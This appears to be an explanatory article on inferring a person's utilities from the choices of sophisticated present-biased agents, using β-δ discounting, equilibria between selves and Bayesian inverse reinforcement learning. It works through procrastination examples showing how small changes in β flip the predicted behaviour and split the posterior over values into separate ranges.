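# Can values be inferred reliably from agents that anticipate their own present bias?

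## What is a sophisticated present-biased agent, and how are its values inferred?

Present bias is the tendency to give pleasures and pains more weight when they are immediate than when they come at any later date. It makes people put off unpleasant work they had meant to do and eat food they had resolved to avoid. Some people know they have this bias and plan around it. They keep no biscuits in the house, or don't join a gym they expect not to visit. Economists call such people *sophisticated*.

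Economists, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers all try to work out what people value from what they do, and sophistication makes this harder. Someone who walks past a gym every day without joining may dislike exercise, or may badly want to be fit but expect to waste the membership. To tell these cases apart, a *value learner* (a system that infers a person's values from their behavior) needs a model of how the person discounts the future and what they expect to do later.

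### Discounting with a bias toward the present

The traditional model in economics is exponential discounting, in which each period of delay multiplies the weight of an outcome by the same factor. It handles short delays badly, because mild impatience from one day to the next implies more impatience over a year than anyone has. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give the example of a person who cares one percent more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded daily, that preference gives the same day next year a weight of 0.026 relative to today, so today would matter about forty times as much.

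The usual repair adds one parameter. In the β-δ model, the agent in period t maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

where uₜ is the utility felt in period t. The long-run discount factor δ applies equally between any two neighbouring future periods. The present-bias parameter β, between 0 and 1, multiplies everything that is not immediate, and does so only once, however distant the outcome. At β = 1 the model reduces to exponential discounting. Phelps and Pollak wrote the formula down in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson applied it to a single person in the 1990s. According to Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, estimates typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. The weights therefore drop sharply after the present and then stay almost level.

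When estimating these parameters, it matters that the weights apply to felt utility rather than payments, since a person with savings can spend before a payment arrives. The modeller's choice of how long "now" lasts also matters, because β applies to everything beyond the current *time step*, the stretch of calendar time that the model treats as one period.

An example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) shows the effect of β. A person must choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Suppose β = 0.8, δ = 1, and each hour costs one unit of utility. On 1 February both dates are in the future, so β discounts both costs equally. The person compares 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 with 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and chooses the seven hours. On 1 April the seven hours are immediate, so β discounts only the eight hours. The person now compares 7 with 6.4 and postpones,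 although neither the work nor their dislike of it has changed.

Because preferences shift like this, economists treat the agent as a series of *selves*. A self is the agent in one period, making decisions with that period's preferences.

### What the agent expects of its later selves

A present-biased agent's behaviour depends on its forecast of its own later choices as well as on how it discounts. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. The agent can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys the membership, it can either exercise, for −16, and then enjoy benefits worth 30, or go home, for 0. The example uses the hyperbolic weights that psychologists favour, 1/(1+t), so rewards at the three steps are multiplied by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

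At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home. At the gym, the effort is immediate, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. The earlier and later selves assign the same rewards but prefer different actions. Skalse and Abate point out that every non-exponential discount function can produce this kind of conflict.

A *naive* agent wrongly expects its future selves to have no present bias. It buys the membership, planning to exercise, but then goes home instead, one unit worse off. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts that the self at the gym will leave. It therefore expects buying to bring −1 and goes straight home. Neither agent gets the outcome its first self wanted most, because that would require a way to bind the later self.

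The β-δ model with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 gives the same behaviour. The full plan is then worth 6 at the outset, and exercising is still worth −1 at the gym.

People presumably fall between these extremes. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) introduced a formal model of the *partially naive* agent, which knows its later selves will be present-biased but underestimates how strongly. Such an agent uses its true β to choose today, but predicts its later choices using a believed β between the true value and 1. In the gym example, a later self exercises only if 30β is at least 16, so β must be at least about 0.533. An agent whose true β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.52 stays home, as a sophisticated agent would. If it believes its β is 0.6, it buys and then fails to exercise, as the fully naive agent does.

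O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that any amount of naivete, however small, can cause severe procrastination in some environment. But Sarver's lecture notes, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024), show that in any fixed decision problem, an agent whose belief about its own present bias is close enough to the truth behaves exactly like a sophisticated one. How close the belief must be depends on the problem.

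Early economic models mostly assumed full sophistication, partly because it means having rational expectations about oneself. The evidence on real people is mixed. People pay for devices that restrict their future choices, which makes sense only if they have some self-knowledge, but they also repeatedly predict that they will quit smoking tomorrow. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that clean data on the degree of naivete have been hard to find.

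### An equilibrium between selves

A sophisticated agent cannot simply pick the best plan and follow it, because its later selves will do what suits them, and each self must take their behaviour as given. The agent is therefore predicted to follow an *equilibrium between selves*, a plan in which each self's choice is best for that self, given what the later selves will do. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, call this game among successive selves the standard approach by now. They count a plan as an equilibrium if no self gains by departing from it for one period while the later selves keep to it.

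When there is a last period, backward induction finds the plan by solving the last self's problem, then the problem of the self before it, and so on back to the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper gives an example in which a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, and seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it, so it does not affect the choice of Saturday. Here β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

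| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Discounted cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | (deadline) | write |
| 3 | 8 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | wait |
| 2 | 5 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | write |
| 1 | 3 | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | wait |

The sophisticated person writes the report on the second Saturday. They foresee that they would put it off again on the third, so the discounted loss from waiting is ½ × 13 rather than ½ × 8. A naive person expects to write it on the third Saturday, keeps waiting, and misses the best film. A person with no present bias writes it on the first Saturday.

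An observer sees only that the agent wrote the report in week two. The agent did so because of what it predicted it would choose on the third Saturday if it waited. Sophisticated agents typically act on predictions of choices that never take place, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret than that of naive agents.

Foresight can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the same person has a coupon for one film over the same four Saturdays, and the films give immediate rewards of 3, 5, 8 and 13. On the third Saturday, the person would take the 8, because the 13 a week later would be worth only 6.5 to them. Anticipating this, they would take the 5 on the second Saturday, because waiting would get them the 8, discounted to 4. They therefore take the 3 on the first Saturday, because waiting would get them the 5, discounted to 2.5. The sophisticated person sees the worst of the four films,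 and a value learner that assumed people choose what they value most would conclude that it was their favourite.

Sarver has some doubts about whether people think this way. If the cost of a task grows by half each period and β = 1/2, a sophisticated agent acts in the first period when the total number of periods is odd and in the second when it is even. He attributes this odd result partly to the equilibrium concept and partly to the artificially rigid deadline, and notes that a later model with uncertainty and no deadline gives more intuitive results.

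Without a last period, backward induction has no starting point, so one must instead look for an equilibrium, a plan where each self's best response is to follow it. An equilibrium without randomness may not exist even when the problem has finitely many states, so Cao and Wang let selves randomise and prove that an equilibrium then exists in a broad class of problems. The natural way to compute one is to replace the plan repeatedly with a smoothed best response to it. This converges when discounting is strong, but in their two-state counterexample with weak discounting it alternates forever between two plans. Some problems also have several equilibria.

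### Inferring utilities from choices

So far the reasoning has run from utilities to behaviour, and a value learner has to run it backwards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, set out how to do this for present-biased agents, and compared their model's inferences with those of human judges. One begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over candidate descriptions of the agent. In their version a candidate specifies the utilities, the strength of discounting, whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, how noisy its choices are, and what it believes about the world. For each candidate one computes the predicted behaviour, which for a sophisticated agent means solving the game between selves. The *likelihood* is the probability that the candidate gives to the choices actually observed. Multiplying it by the prior and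 rescaling gives the *posterior*, the probability distribution over candidates after the choices have come in:

P(candidate | choices) ∝ P(choices | candidate) × P(candidate)

In the program, naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they simulate their next decision. The naive agent keeps counting delay from today, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, as its later self will when actually making that decision.

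A model that allowed no mistakes would give zero likelihood to any candidate after a single slip. Most models therefore use *softmax choice*, in which better options are more probable but not certain. If Q(a) is the value of option a to the current self, the agent chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/s) / Σ exp(Q(b)/s)

where the sum runs over all the available options b. The noise scale s sets how erratic the agent is. Near zero it almost always takes the best option, and at large values it chooses almost at random. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the same rule arose both in machine learning and in economics. The economic version has no mistakes in it: the agent chooses perfectly, given passing influences on each option that the analyst cannot see.

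Suppose a member with β = 1/2 and s = 1 is standing at the gym, and the benefit of exercise is either 30 or 34, with equal prior probability. Exercising is then worth −1 or +1 to the present self, so the member leaves with probability 0.73 if the benefit is 30 and 0.27 if it is 34. After one departure, the posterior probability that the benefit is 30 is 0.73, and after three it is 0.95. Each posterior becomes the next prior, and *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses this cycle to model how people learn what others value.

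That was the agent's last real decision, so it involved no forecast of later selves. The decision whether to buy does depend on such a forecast. Suppose the agent declines the membership, noise is negligible, and the benefit b is unknown. If the agent has no present bias, declining implies that b is at most 17, the combined cost of fee and effort. If it is naive with β = 1/2, the limit is 18. If it is sophisticated with β = 1/2, declining implies only that b is below 32, because any smaller benefit would leave the later self unwilling to exercise. The same refusal is therefore evidence that exercise does the person little good under the first two assumptions, but is compatible with a benefit nearly twice as large under the third.

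The agent's predicted choices also depend on where noise enters the model. In the formulation of Evans and colleagues, a sophisticated agent expects its later selves to be noisy too. Skalse and Abate first solve the game between noiseless selves, then add noise only to the resulting choices. With β = 1/2, δ = 1, s = 1 and a benefit of 30, the later self in the first approach exercises by accident on 27 percent of visits. That makes the membership attractive enough that the agent buys it with probability 0.71, compared with 0.27 in the second approach.

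The analyst rarely knows the discounting or the noise in advance, so it makes sense to estimate them together with the utilities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models playing social dilemmas. It fits preferences alongside an exponential discount factor, a tendency to plan only one step ahead and several kinds of noise, because decision-making errors could otherwise be mistaken for preferences. The joint model predicted held-out choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. However, joint estimation allows more possible explanations for a given choice, and different utilities can produce identical behaviour even when the analyst knows how the agent decides.

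Every utility estimate for a sophisticated agent depends on a predicted equilibrium, which can change abruptly as β changes. If the benefit of exercise is 30, δ = 1 and there is no noise, the agent declines the membership at β = 0.53 but buys one and exercises at β = 0.54. An error of 0.01 in an analyst's assumption about β could therefore change the utilities inferred from the person's choices.

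## Why can a slight change in present bias flip the predicted behaviour?

The gym problem has only one later choice, so the predicted behaviour flips only once as β rises. When there are several later choices, each depending on the ones after it, the behaviour can flip back. A strongly biased person and an unbiased one may then do the same thing on the same day, while a moderately biased person does something else.

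### The report and the four films

In the film example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper, a person who writes a report on a Saturday misses that day's film. The films, in order, are a mediocre one worth 3, a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and a Johnny Depp film worth 13. As before, δ = 1. The example is small enough to solve for every value of β.

O'Donoghue and Rabin solve the example only at β = 1/2, but their decision rule works for any β. A self writes now if today's cost is at most β times the cost on the date a later self would write. The ranges below come from applying this rule to every value of β and are not in their paper.

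On Saturday 4 the person has to write. The Saturday 3 self compares 8 with 13β, so it writes only if β is at least 8/13, or about 0.615. The Saturday 2 self's choice depends on what the Saturday 3 self would do. If the Saturday 3 self would wait, the Saturday 2 self compares 5 with 13β and writes if β is at least 5/13, or about 0.385. If the Saturday 3 self would write, the Saturday 2 self compares 5 with 8β and writes only if β is at least 0.625. The Saturday 1 self compares 3 with β times 5, 8 or 13, depending on which later self would write.

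| β | Saturday 1 self | Saturday 2 self | Saturday 3 self | Date of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.231 (3/13) | wait | wait | wait | Saturday 4 |
| 0.231 to 0.385 (5/13) | write | wait | wait | Saturday 1 |
| 0.385 to 0.6 | wait | write | wait | Saturday 2 |
| 0.6 to 0.615 (8/13) | write | write | wait | Saturday 1 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | write | wait | write | Saturday 1 |
| 0.625 and above | write | write | write | Saturday 1 |

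As β rises, the predicted date for finishing the report moves from Saturday 4 to Saturday 1, then to Saturday 2, then back to Saturday 1. A *switch point* is a parameter value at which the predicted equilibrium changes from one plan to another. This problem has five switch points, but only three change the date. At the other two, β = 0.615 and β = 0.625, the later selves change what they would do with an unfinished report, but the person still finishes it on Saturday 1.

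The next table gives the arithmetic on either side of 0.385 and of 0.6. Each cell compares the cost of writing now with the discounted cost of waiting.

| Self | β = 0.38 | β = 0.39 | β = 0.59 | β = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 3 | 8 > 4.94, wait | 8 > 5.07, wait | 8 > 7.67, wait | 8 > 7.93, wait |
| Saturday 2 | 5 > 4.94, wait | 5 < 5.07, write | 5 < 7.67, write | 5 < 7.93, write |
| Saturday 1 | 3 < 4.94, write | 3 > 1.95, wait | 3 > 2.95, wait | 3 < 3.05, write |

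The two switches have different causes. At 0.6, the later selves have the same plans just below the threshold as just above it, and only the Saturday 1 self's choice between 3 now and 5 next week changes. That self is close to indifferent between the two options on both sides of the threshold.

At β = 0.385, the Saturday 2 self is close to indifferent, but the Saturday 1 self has a clear preference on either side of that value. At β = 0.38, the Saturday 1 self expects that waiting would mean missing the Johnny Depp film, so it prefers writing now by nearly 2 units. At β = 0.39, it expects the Saturday 2 self to write the report, so it prefers waiting by about 1 unit. Its preference reverses without passing through indifference.

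The model predicts that a person with β = 0.3 and a person with β = 0.9 will both write the report on Saturday 1. The person with β = 0.3 writes early because they know they would otherwise put it off until the last week, while the person with β = 0.9 does so because missing the first film is the smallest loss. An observer would have to know which β the person has before inferring from the date how much they like each film.

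Away from the switch points, backward induction gives exactly one plan for each β, so the flips don't come from choosing among several equilibria. At a tie, there can be more than one plan. At β = 5/13, the Saturday 2 self is indifferent between writing and waiting. If it would write, the Saturday 1 self waits, and if it would wait, the Saturday 1 self writes, so both plans are equilibria. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by assuming that people who are indifferent act at once, and they note that ties arise only at exceptional parameter values.

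### How a late change travels back to the start

Raising β affects a sophisticated agent in two ways. It makes future costs count for more, which gives the agent a reason to do the work now. It also changes what the agent's later selves will do, which can make waiting safer or riskier. The first effect is gradual, but the second comes in jumps because a later self either writes or doesn't.

Both effects show up in what waiting costs the Saturday 1 self:

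- Up to β = 0.385, waiting costs 13β, because the report would end up on Saturday 4.
- At 0.385 the cost drops from 5 to 1.92, because the Saturday 2 self has started to write. It then rises again as 5β.
- At 0.615 it jumps from 3.08 to 4.92, because the report would now end up on Saturday 3.
- At 0.625 it drops from 5 to about 3.13, because the Saturday 2 self is writing again, and after that it is 5β once more.

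The jump at 0.615 begins with the Saturday 3 self, which becomes just patient enough to write. This gives the Saturday 2 self a reason to wait, since waiting now means missing the great film instead of the Johnny Depp one. The Saturday 1 self can then no longer count on the work getting done next week, which was its best reason to wait, so it writes. Each self switches to the opposite of what the next self has switched to, so the changes alternate between writing and waiting back towards the present.

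In O'Donoghue and Rabin's numbers nobody would notice, because the Saturday 1 self was writing anyway. But suppose the first film is worth 4 instead of 3 and everything else stays the same. The sophisticated person now does this:

| β | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the report | Saturday 4 | Saturday 1 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 1 | Saturday 2 | Saturday 1 |

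As β rises from 0.61 to 0.63, the predicted date changes and then changes back. Even an estimate of β to two decimal places, far more precise than anyone could hope to get from real data, would barely be enough to predict which Saturday the agent will do the task. The odd-and-even pattern that Sarver found for tasks whose cost grows steadily is the same alternation, worked backward from a later deadline.

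The predicted behaviour can reverse even with only three payment dates. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter of online teaching notes, describes a library user who can pay a fine of $10 today, $15 next week or $25 the week after, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The sophisticated user pays today because they know that if they waited, they would put it off again next week and end up paying $25. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives a payment of $25 below 0.4, $10 from 0.4 to 0.6, $15 from 0.6 to 0.667, and $10 above that. A user with β = 0.65 pays more than one with β = 0.5 because they trust themselves to pay next week, which makes waiting tempting.

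Whether the change alternates depends on what is immediate. In the fine and the report, the cost is immediate, and a diligent successor is an excuse for delay. In the coupon version of the film example, where the person can see only one of the four films, the reward is immediate. There a patient successor is a reason for patience, because waiting pays off only if the next self will wait too. So when a late self changes, the earlier selves tend to change in the same direction:

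| β | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film the sophisticated person sees | mediocre (3) | good (5) | Johnny Depp (13) |

The Saturday 3 self would take the great film at β = 0.61 (8 against 7.93) but wait for the last one at β = 0.62 (8 against 8.06), which makes waiting worthwhile for every earlier self too. As β rises, the prediction never moves back to an earlier film, but a change of 0.03 takes it from the worst film to the best. For a naive person with the same coupon, the prediction moves to the next film at each of β = 0.231, 0.385 and 0.615.

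O'Donoghue and Rabin think some of this behaviour is familiar from real life. In another of their examples, a person has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either other day, while the televised sport they would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 respectively. Someone without present bias writes on Saturday. At β = 1/2, the sophisticated person writes on Friday, accepting a worse paper to avoid putting it off until Sunday.

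In this example, the predicted day is Sunday when β is below 0.429, Friday when β is between 0.429 and 0.615, and Saturday when β is above 0.615. As β rises, the prediction therefore moves from the last day to the first, then to the middle one. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect such pre-emptive action in real life, particularly when choices are all-or-nothing. They are more doubtful about other effects of sophistication, which they consider perverse and probably rather rare.

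### Naive agents jump too, but they don't go back

In any model where people always take the better option, a small change in the options can flip the predicted choice. For example, a shopper who always buys the cheaper of two identical products can switch brands when one price moves by a penny. Present bias adds more points where such a flip can happen, even for agents that don't anticipate their own bias.

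*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) gives an example with two naive runners, Alice and Bob, who have two weeks to train for a race. Each week they choose between an easy workout, which always costs 1, and a hard one, which costs 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then costs 13 after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each.

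At β = 1/2, the all-easy and all-hard plans look equally good at the start, because 1 + ½ × 14 and 3 + ½ × 10 are both 8. Alice's β is slightly below 1/2, so she starts with the easy workout and sticks to it, for a total cost of 15. Bob's is slightly above, so he starts with the hard one. A week later, the second hard workout is immediate, and continuing has a perceived cost of 9.5, compared with 9 for switching. He switches, and his total cost is 20, higher than Alice's even though he is less biased. The best plan has a total cost of 13.

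A naive agent can also change its behaviour sharply, and for the worse, when β rises a little. But it can't return to a course of action it has dropped as β keeps rising. The naive person with the report is the simplest example. They always believe they will write next week if they don't write now, so they compare 3 with 5β, then 5 with 8β, then 8 with 13β. Below β = 0.6, all three comparisons favour waiting, and they write the report on Saturday 4. From 0.6 upward they write on Saturday 1, and no higher value of β changes that. If the first film is worth 4 instead of 3, the date moves from Saturday 4 to 3 to 2 to 1 as β rises.

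Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, proved that this holds for naive agents in general. They represent a task as a network of states joined by steps, each with a cost, which the agent must cross from start to goal. At every state, a naive agent's perceived cost for a next step is the step's immediate cost plus β times the cost of the lowest-cost route from there to the goal. That route does not depend on β, because the agent expects to behave perfectly later. The perceived cost of each step is therefore a straight line when plotted against β, and each line is the lowest over at most one unbroken range of β.

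A naive agent therefore makes each choice only for values of β within a single interval. The same is true of each complete route, because a route is a series of such choices. Kleinberg and Oren also showed that, across all values of β, the agent takes at most as many different routes as the network has steps, because each time the route changes, at least one step drops out of it permanently.

The proof fails for sophisticated agents because the route they expect to take from the next state also depends on β. For the Saturday 1 self, the cost of waiting follows parts of three straight lines, 13β, 5β and 8β, with jumps between them. As β increases, it can therefore cross a fixed cost of 3 or 4 several times.

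Sophistication does not make the predictions worse in every respect. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task must be done once, a sophisticated person never does it later than a naive person with the same β. The naive person's only jump, at β = 0.6, is from missing the best film to missing the worst, which is also larger than the sophisticated person's jump at that point.

### Reversals in larger problems

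*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies sophisticated agents in the same kind of network and finds the reversals there too. In its example, the agent can take a route with steps costing 3 and 2, or one with steps costing 1 and 5. Halfway along the second route, the agent can put off the 5 at no immediate cost, but doing so leads to a step costing 49.

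At β = 1 the agent takes the first route because its total cost is lower. At β = 0.5 it takes the second, since the early saving outweighs the discounted later cost and it expects to accept the cost of 5 when the time comes. At β = 0.1 it knows it would not accept the 5, because 49 discounted is only 4.9, so it takes the first route to avoid the temptation. These switches occur at β values of about 0.667 and 0.102. Below a third threshold, at about 0.043, the agent is so biased that it takes the second route even though it knows it will incur the 49.

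Changing the utilities while holding β fixed can cause the same chain of reactions. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an agent with β = 1/2 who faces a task with a reward at the end. The first stage costs 3. The agent can then do the second stage immediately, also at a cost of 3, or wait one period at no cost and do it at a cost of 5.

- With a reward of 9, the agent would never pay the 5, because half of 9 is only 4.5. Postponing would mean giving up, so it can rely on itself to do the second stage on time. The whole task then looks like 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, and it starts.
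- With a reward of 10, paying the 5 becomes just worthwhile, so the agent knows it would postpone. The task now looks like 3 + ½ × 5 = 5.5 against a reward of 5, and it refuses to start.
- With a reward of 11, it starts again, expecting to postpone.

Offering this agent a larger reward can thus make it refuse. In larger networks built on the same principle, the rewards that get a sophisticated agent to the goal can fall into separate ranges, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the network. A refusal would then be compatible with many separate ranges of the reward, and the agent would accept the rewards between them.

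Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when all the consequences are costs, a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times the smallest possible total. At β = 0.95 that limit is about 5 percent above the minimum, so a switch there can only be between plans with nearly the same total cost. Those plans may still have quite different dates or actions, and an observer sees the actions. The guarantee also fails when the immediate consequences are rewards. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very slight bias can then cause a sophisticated person large losses, if there are enough periods for patience to unravel as it does with the film coupon.

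It is harder to say how often such reversals happen in typical problems. The examples prove that reversals are possible, but they use numbers chosen to produce them. Kleinberg and colleagues left open which routes a sophisticated agent can take as β varies, and whether the number of routes has a useful upper limit like the one for naive agents. Choukhmane (2022), discussing Maxted's *Present Bias Unconstrained*, shows that the jumps also appear outside yes-or-no choices, when a sophisticated person chooses how much to save.

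## What happens to the inferred utilities when the prediction flips?

The film example used known utilities to predict when the person would write the report, but a value learner has to infer the utilities from that date. Suppose an analyst knows that the first three films are worth 3, 5 and 8 to the person, but does not know the value x of the last one. Before seeing the date, the analyst considers every x from 0 to 20 equally likely. The person is sophisticated, has δ = 1 and makes no mistakes. O'Donoghue and Rabin fixed x at 13, so the results here follow from their decision rule but are not in their paper.

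### One date, two ranges of value

With β = 0.59, we can work backward from the deadline. The Saturday 3 self compares 8 with 0.59x, so it writes if x is at least 13.56. If the Saturday 3 self would write, the Saturday 2 self compares 5 with 0.59 × 8 = 4.72 and waits. Otherwise, the Saturday 2 self compares 5 with 0.59x and writes if x is at least 8.47. The Saturday 1 self compares 3 with the discounted cost of waiting, which depends on when a later self would write.

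| Value of the last film (x) | Saturday 3 self | Saturday 2 self | Cost of waiting, for the Saturday 1 self | Date of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5.08 | wait | wait | 0.59x, less than 3 | Saturday 4 |
| 5.08 to 8.47 | wait | wait | 0.59x, between 3 and 5 | Saturday 1 |
| 8.47 to 13.56 | wait | write | 0.59 × 5 = 2.95 | Saturday 2 |
| 13.56 to 20 | write | wait | 0.59 × 8 = 4.72 | Saturday 1 |

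If the agent writes the report on Saturday 2, x is between 8.47 and 13.56. If the agent writes it on Saturday 1, x is either between 5.08 and 8.47 or above 13.56.

The person has a different reason not to wait in each of the two ranges. If the last film is only fairly good, no later self would give up a film to save it, so a person who waits will miss it. If it is superb, the Saturday 3 self would write to save it, and the Saturday 2 self would rely on that and wait, so waiting now means missing the film worth 8. The Saturday 1 self can count on the work getting done next week, which means giving up a film worth 5, only when the last film's value is in the middle.

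Because the person makes no mistakes, the likelihood of the observed date is 1 for some values of x and 0 for the rest. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the surviving values and rescaled. After a report on Saturday 1, the lower range is 3.39 wide and the upper range 6.44 wide, so they get probabilities of 0.34 and 0.66. A posterior like this, with separate peaks or regions of support, is called *multimodal*. The midpoints of the ranges are 6.78 and 16.78, so its mean is

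0.345 × 6.78 + 0.655 × 16.78 ≈ 13.3

The estimate x = 13.3 is inside the gap. If x were 13.3, a person with β = 0.59 would have written on Saturday 2, so the estimate is inconsistent with the observation it came from.

The set of surviving values can also split into separate pieces in other statistical problems, though perhaps not often. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) gives an example from the analysis of survival times, where slightly changing any of several numbers rejoins the pieces. No such example turned up under the more natural version of the method, which suggests that they are rare there. The split in the film problem is less fragile, since with this prior a report on Saturday 1 gives two separate ranges for x at every β between 0.4 and 0.6. At β = 0.5, for instance, x is either between 6 and 10 or above 16.

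### What changes between β = 0.59 and β = 0.61

At β = 0.61 the thresholds for the later selves barely change. The Saturday 3 self writes if x is at least 13.11, and the Saturday 2 self writes if x is at least 8.20 but less than 13.11. However, β is now above 0.6, the point above which the Saturday 1 self stops leaving the work to the Saturday 2 self, so the Saturday 1 self writes whenever x is at least 4.92.

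The next table shows what each date implies about x, for sophisticated and naive people.

| Date observed | Sophisticated, β = 0.59 | Sophisticated, β = 0.61 | Naive, β = 0.59 | Naive, β = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 1 | 5.08 to 8.47, or 13.56 to 20 | 4.92 to 20 | impossible | 4.92 to 20 |
| Saturday 2 | 8.47 to 13.56 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Saturday 3 | impossible | impossible | 13.56 to 20 | impossible |
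| Saturday 4 | below 5.08 | below 4.92 | below 13.56 | below 4.92 |

After a report on Saturday 1, a value such as x = 11 is impossible at β = 0.59 but as probable as any other value still possible at β = 0.61. Yet the posterior mean moves only from 13.3 to 12.5. An analyst who changed β slightly and checked only the mean would conclude that β didn't matter much.

If the person writes on Saturday 2 and the analyst has assumed β = 0.61, no value of x fits, so every likelihood is zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. This at least clearly shows that some assumption is wrong. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, Tamer and Walker (2026) turn this into a formal test. They first estimate the choice probabilities, then work out which utilities are compatible with them. With enough data, the posterior probability that no utilities are compatible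 reveals a misspecified model.

Most applied models include some allowance for error, which removes the warning. Suppose that 2 percent of the time the recorded date is an error, equally likely to be any of the four Saturdays. At β = 0.61, a recorded date of Saturday 2 then has a likelihood of 0.005 for every value of x, so the posterior is the same as the prior, uniform from 0 to 20. The learner has treated a perfectly informative choice as a recording error, and its estimate of x doesn't show this.

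The trouble does show up in the model's overall probability for the observation, averaged over the prior on x. This probability is 0.005 at β = 0.61 and about 0.25 at β = 0.59, so the date favors the lower value by roughly 50 to 1. A learner that holds β fixed has no reason to calculate this ratio.

The naive person's columns also contain impossible dates, two at each value of β. A naive person with β = 0.59 never writes on either of the first two Saturdays, so a report on Saturday 1 would show that the person wasn't naive. But each possible date leaves a single interval for x. On each of the first three Saturdays, a naive person compares the cost of writing now with β times the smallest later cost. Raising x never lowers that smallest later cost, so it never delays the report. As x rises, a sophisticated person may write earlier, then later, then earlier again.

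### Means, best estimates and error bars

A mean that falls in an excluded region still minimises the expected squared error, and it is the right number for some decisions. Suppose a friend who knows only that the report was written on Saturday 1 can buy the person a ticket to the last film, at a price equivalent to 12 units of utility. The film's expected value is 13.3, so buying the ticket is worthwhile on average, even though there is a 34 percent chance that the film is worth less than 8.5.

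The mean is misleading when the learner uses it to model the person. A system that stored x = 13.3 and used it to plan the person's month would predict that they would leave the report until the second Saturday. To predict choices, the system would have to compute a prediction for each remaining value of x and then average those predictions.

The posterior median, 15.1, fits the data but doesn't reflect the lower range. The most probable value isn't much use either. With a uniform prior, all the surviving values are equally probable. If the prior were a bell curve centred on 10, the posterior density would peak at the edge of the gap, just below 8.47. That estimate would be consistent with the observed date at β = 0.59 but not at β = 0.595.

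Error bars usually come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best estimate, with a sharper peak giving a smaller standard error. Here the log-likelihood is flat, so the curvature is zero and the formula gives no finite standard error. An analyst who instead measured the spread of the surviving values near the estimate would report either 6.8 ± 1.0 or 16.8 ± 1.9, depending on the starting point. The standard deviation of the whole posterior is 5.0, and nearly all of that comes from not knowing which range is right.

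A single interval that covers every value the model allows has to run from 5.08 to 20, and the model has ruled out about a third of that range. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, measured the excess length in a related problem, estimating the effect of a treatment when the data can't settle which of several causal diagrams is right. The diagrams can fit equally well but imply quite different effects, and a single interval that is valid under all of them has to contain everything between those effects. It can be longer than the interval of someone who knew the right diagram by a factor that grows with the square root of the sample size. If the analyst instead reports a union of separate intervals, one for each diagram, the extra length stays within a fixed factor however large the sample becomes.

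The same approach works for the film. The two ranges, 5.08 to 8.47 and 13.56 to 20, are together shorter than any single interval that contains both, and they leave out values that contradict the data. This result still assumes that β = 0.59.

### Averaging over β

One could object that the analyst should not have fixed β, since nobody knows a person's β to two decimal places. A Bayesian analyst would put a prior on β as well and average over it. The sharp gap might then turn out to be an artefact of assuming an exact β.

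Suppose β is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, independently of x, and the person writes on Saturday 1. For each x, we need the share of β values that predict this date.

- At x = 7, the later selves would both wait at every β in the range, so waiting would cost the Saturday 1 self 7β. That is always at least 3.5, so every β predicts Saturday 1.
- At x = 11, the Saturday 2 self would write at every β in the range. The Saturday 1 self therefore compares 3 with 5β and writes only if β is at least 0.6, which is half the range.
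- At x = 17, the Saturday 3 self would write at every β in the range. The Saturday 2 self would wait below β = 0.625 and write above it. In both cases the Saturday 1 self prefers to write now, so every β predicts Saturday 1.

So x = 11 has half the support of x = 7 or x = 17. The gap has become a dip that starts at about x = 8.3, is deepest between 10 and 13.3, and ends at 16.

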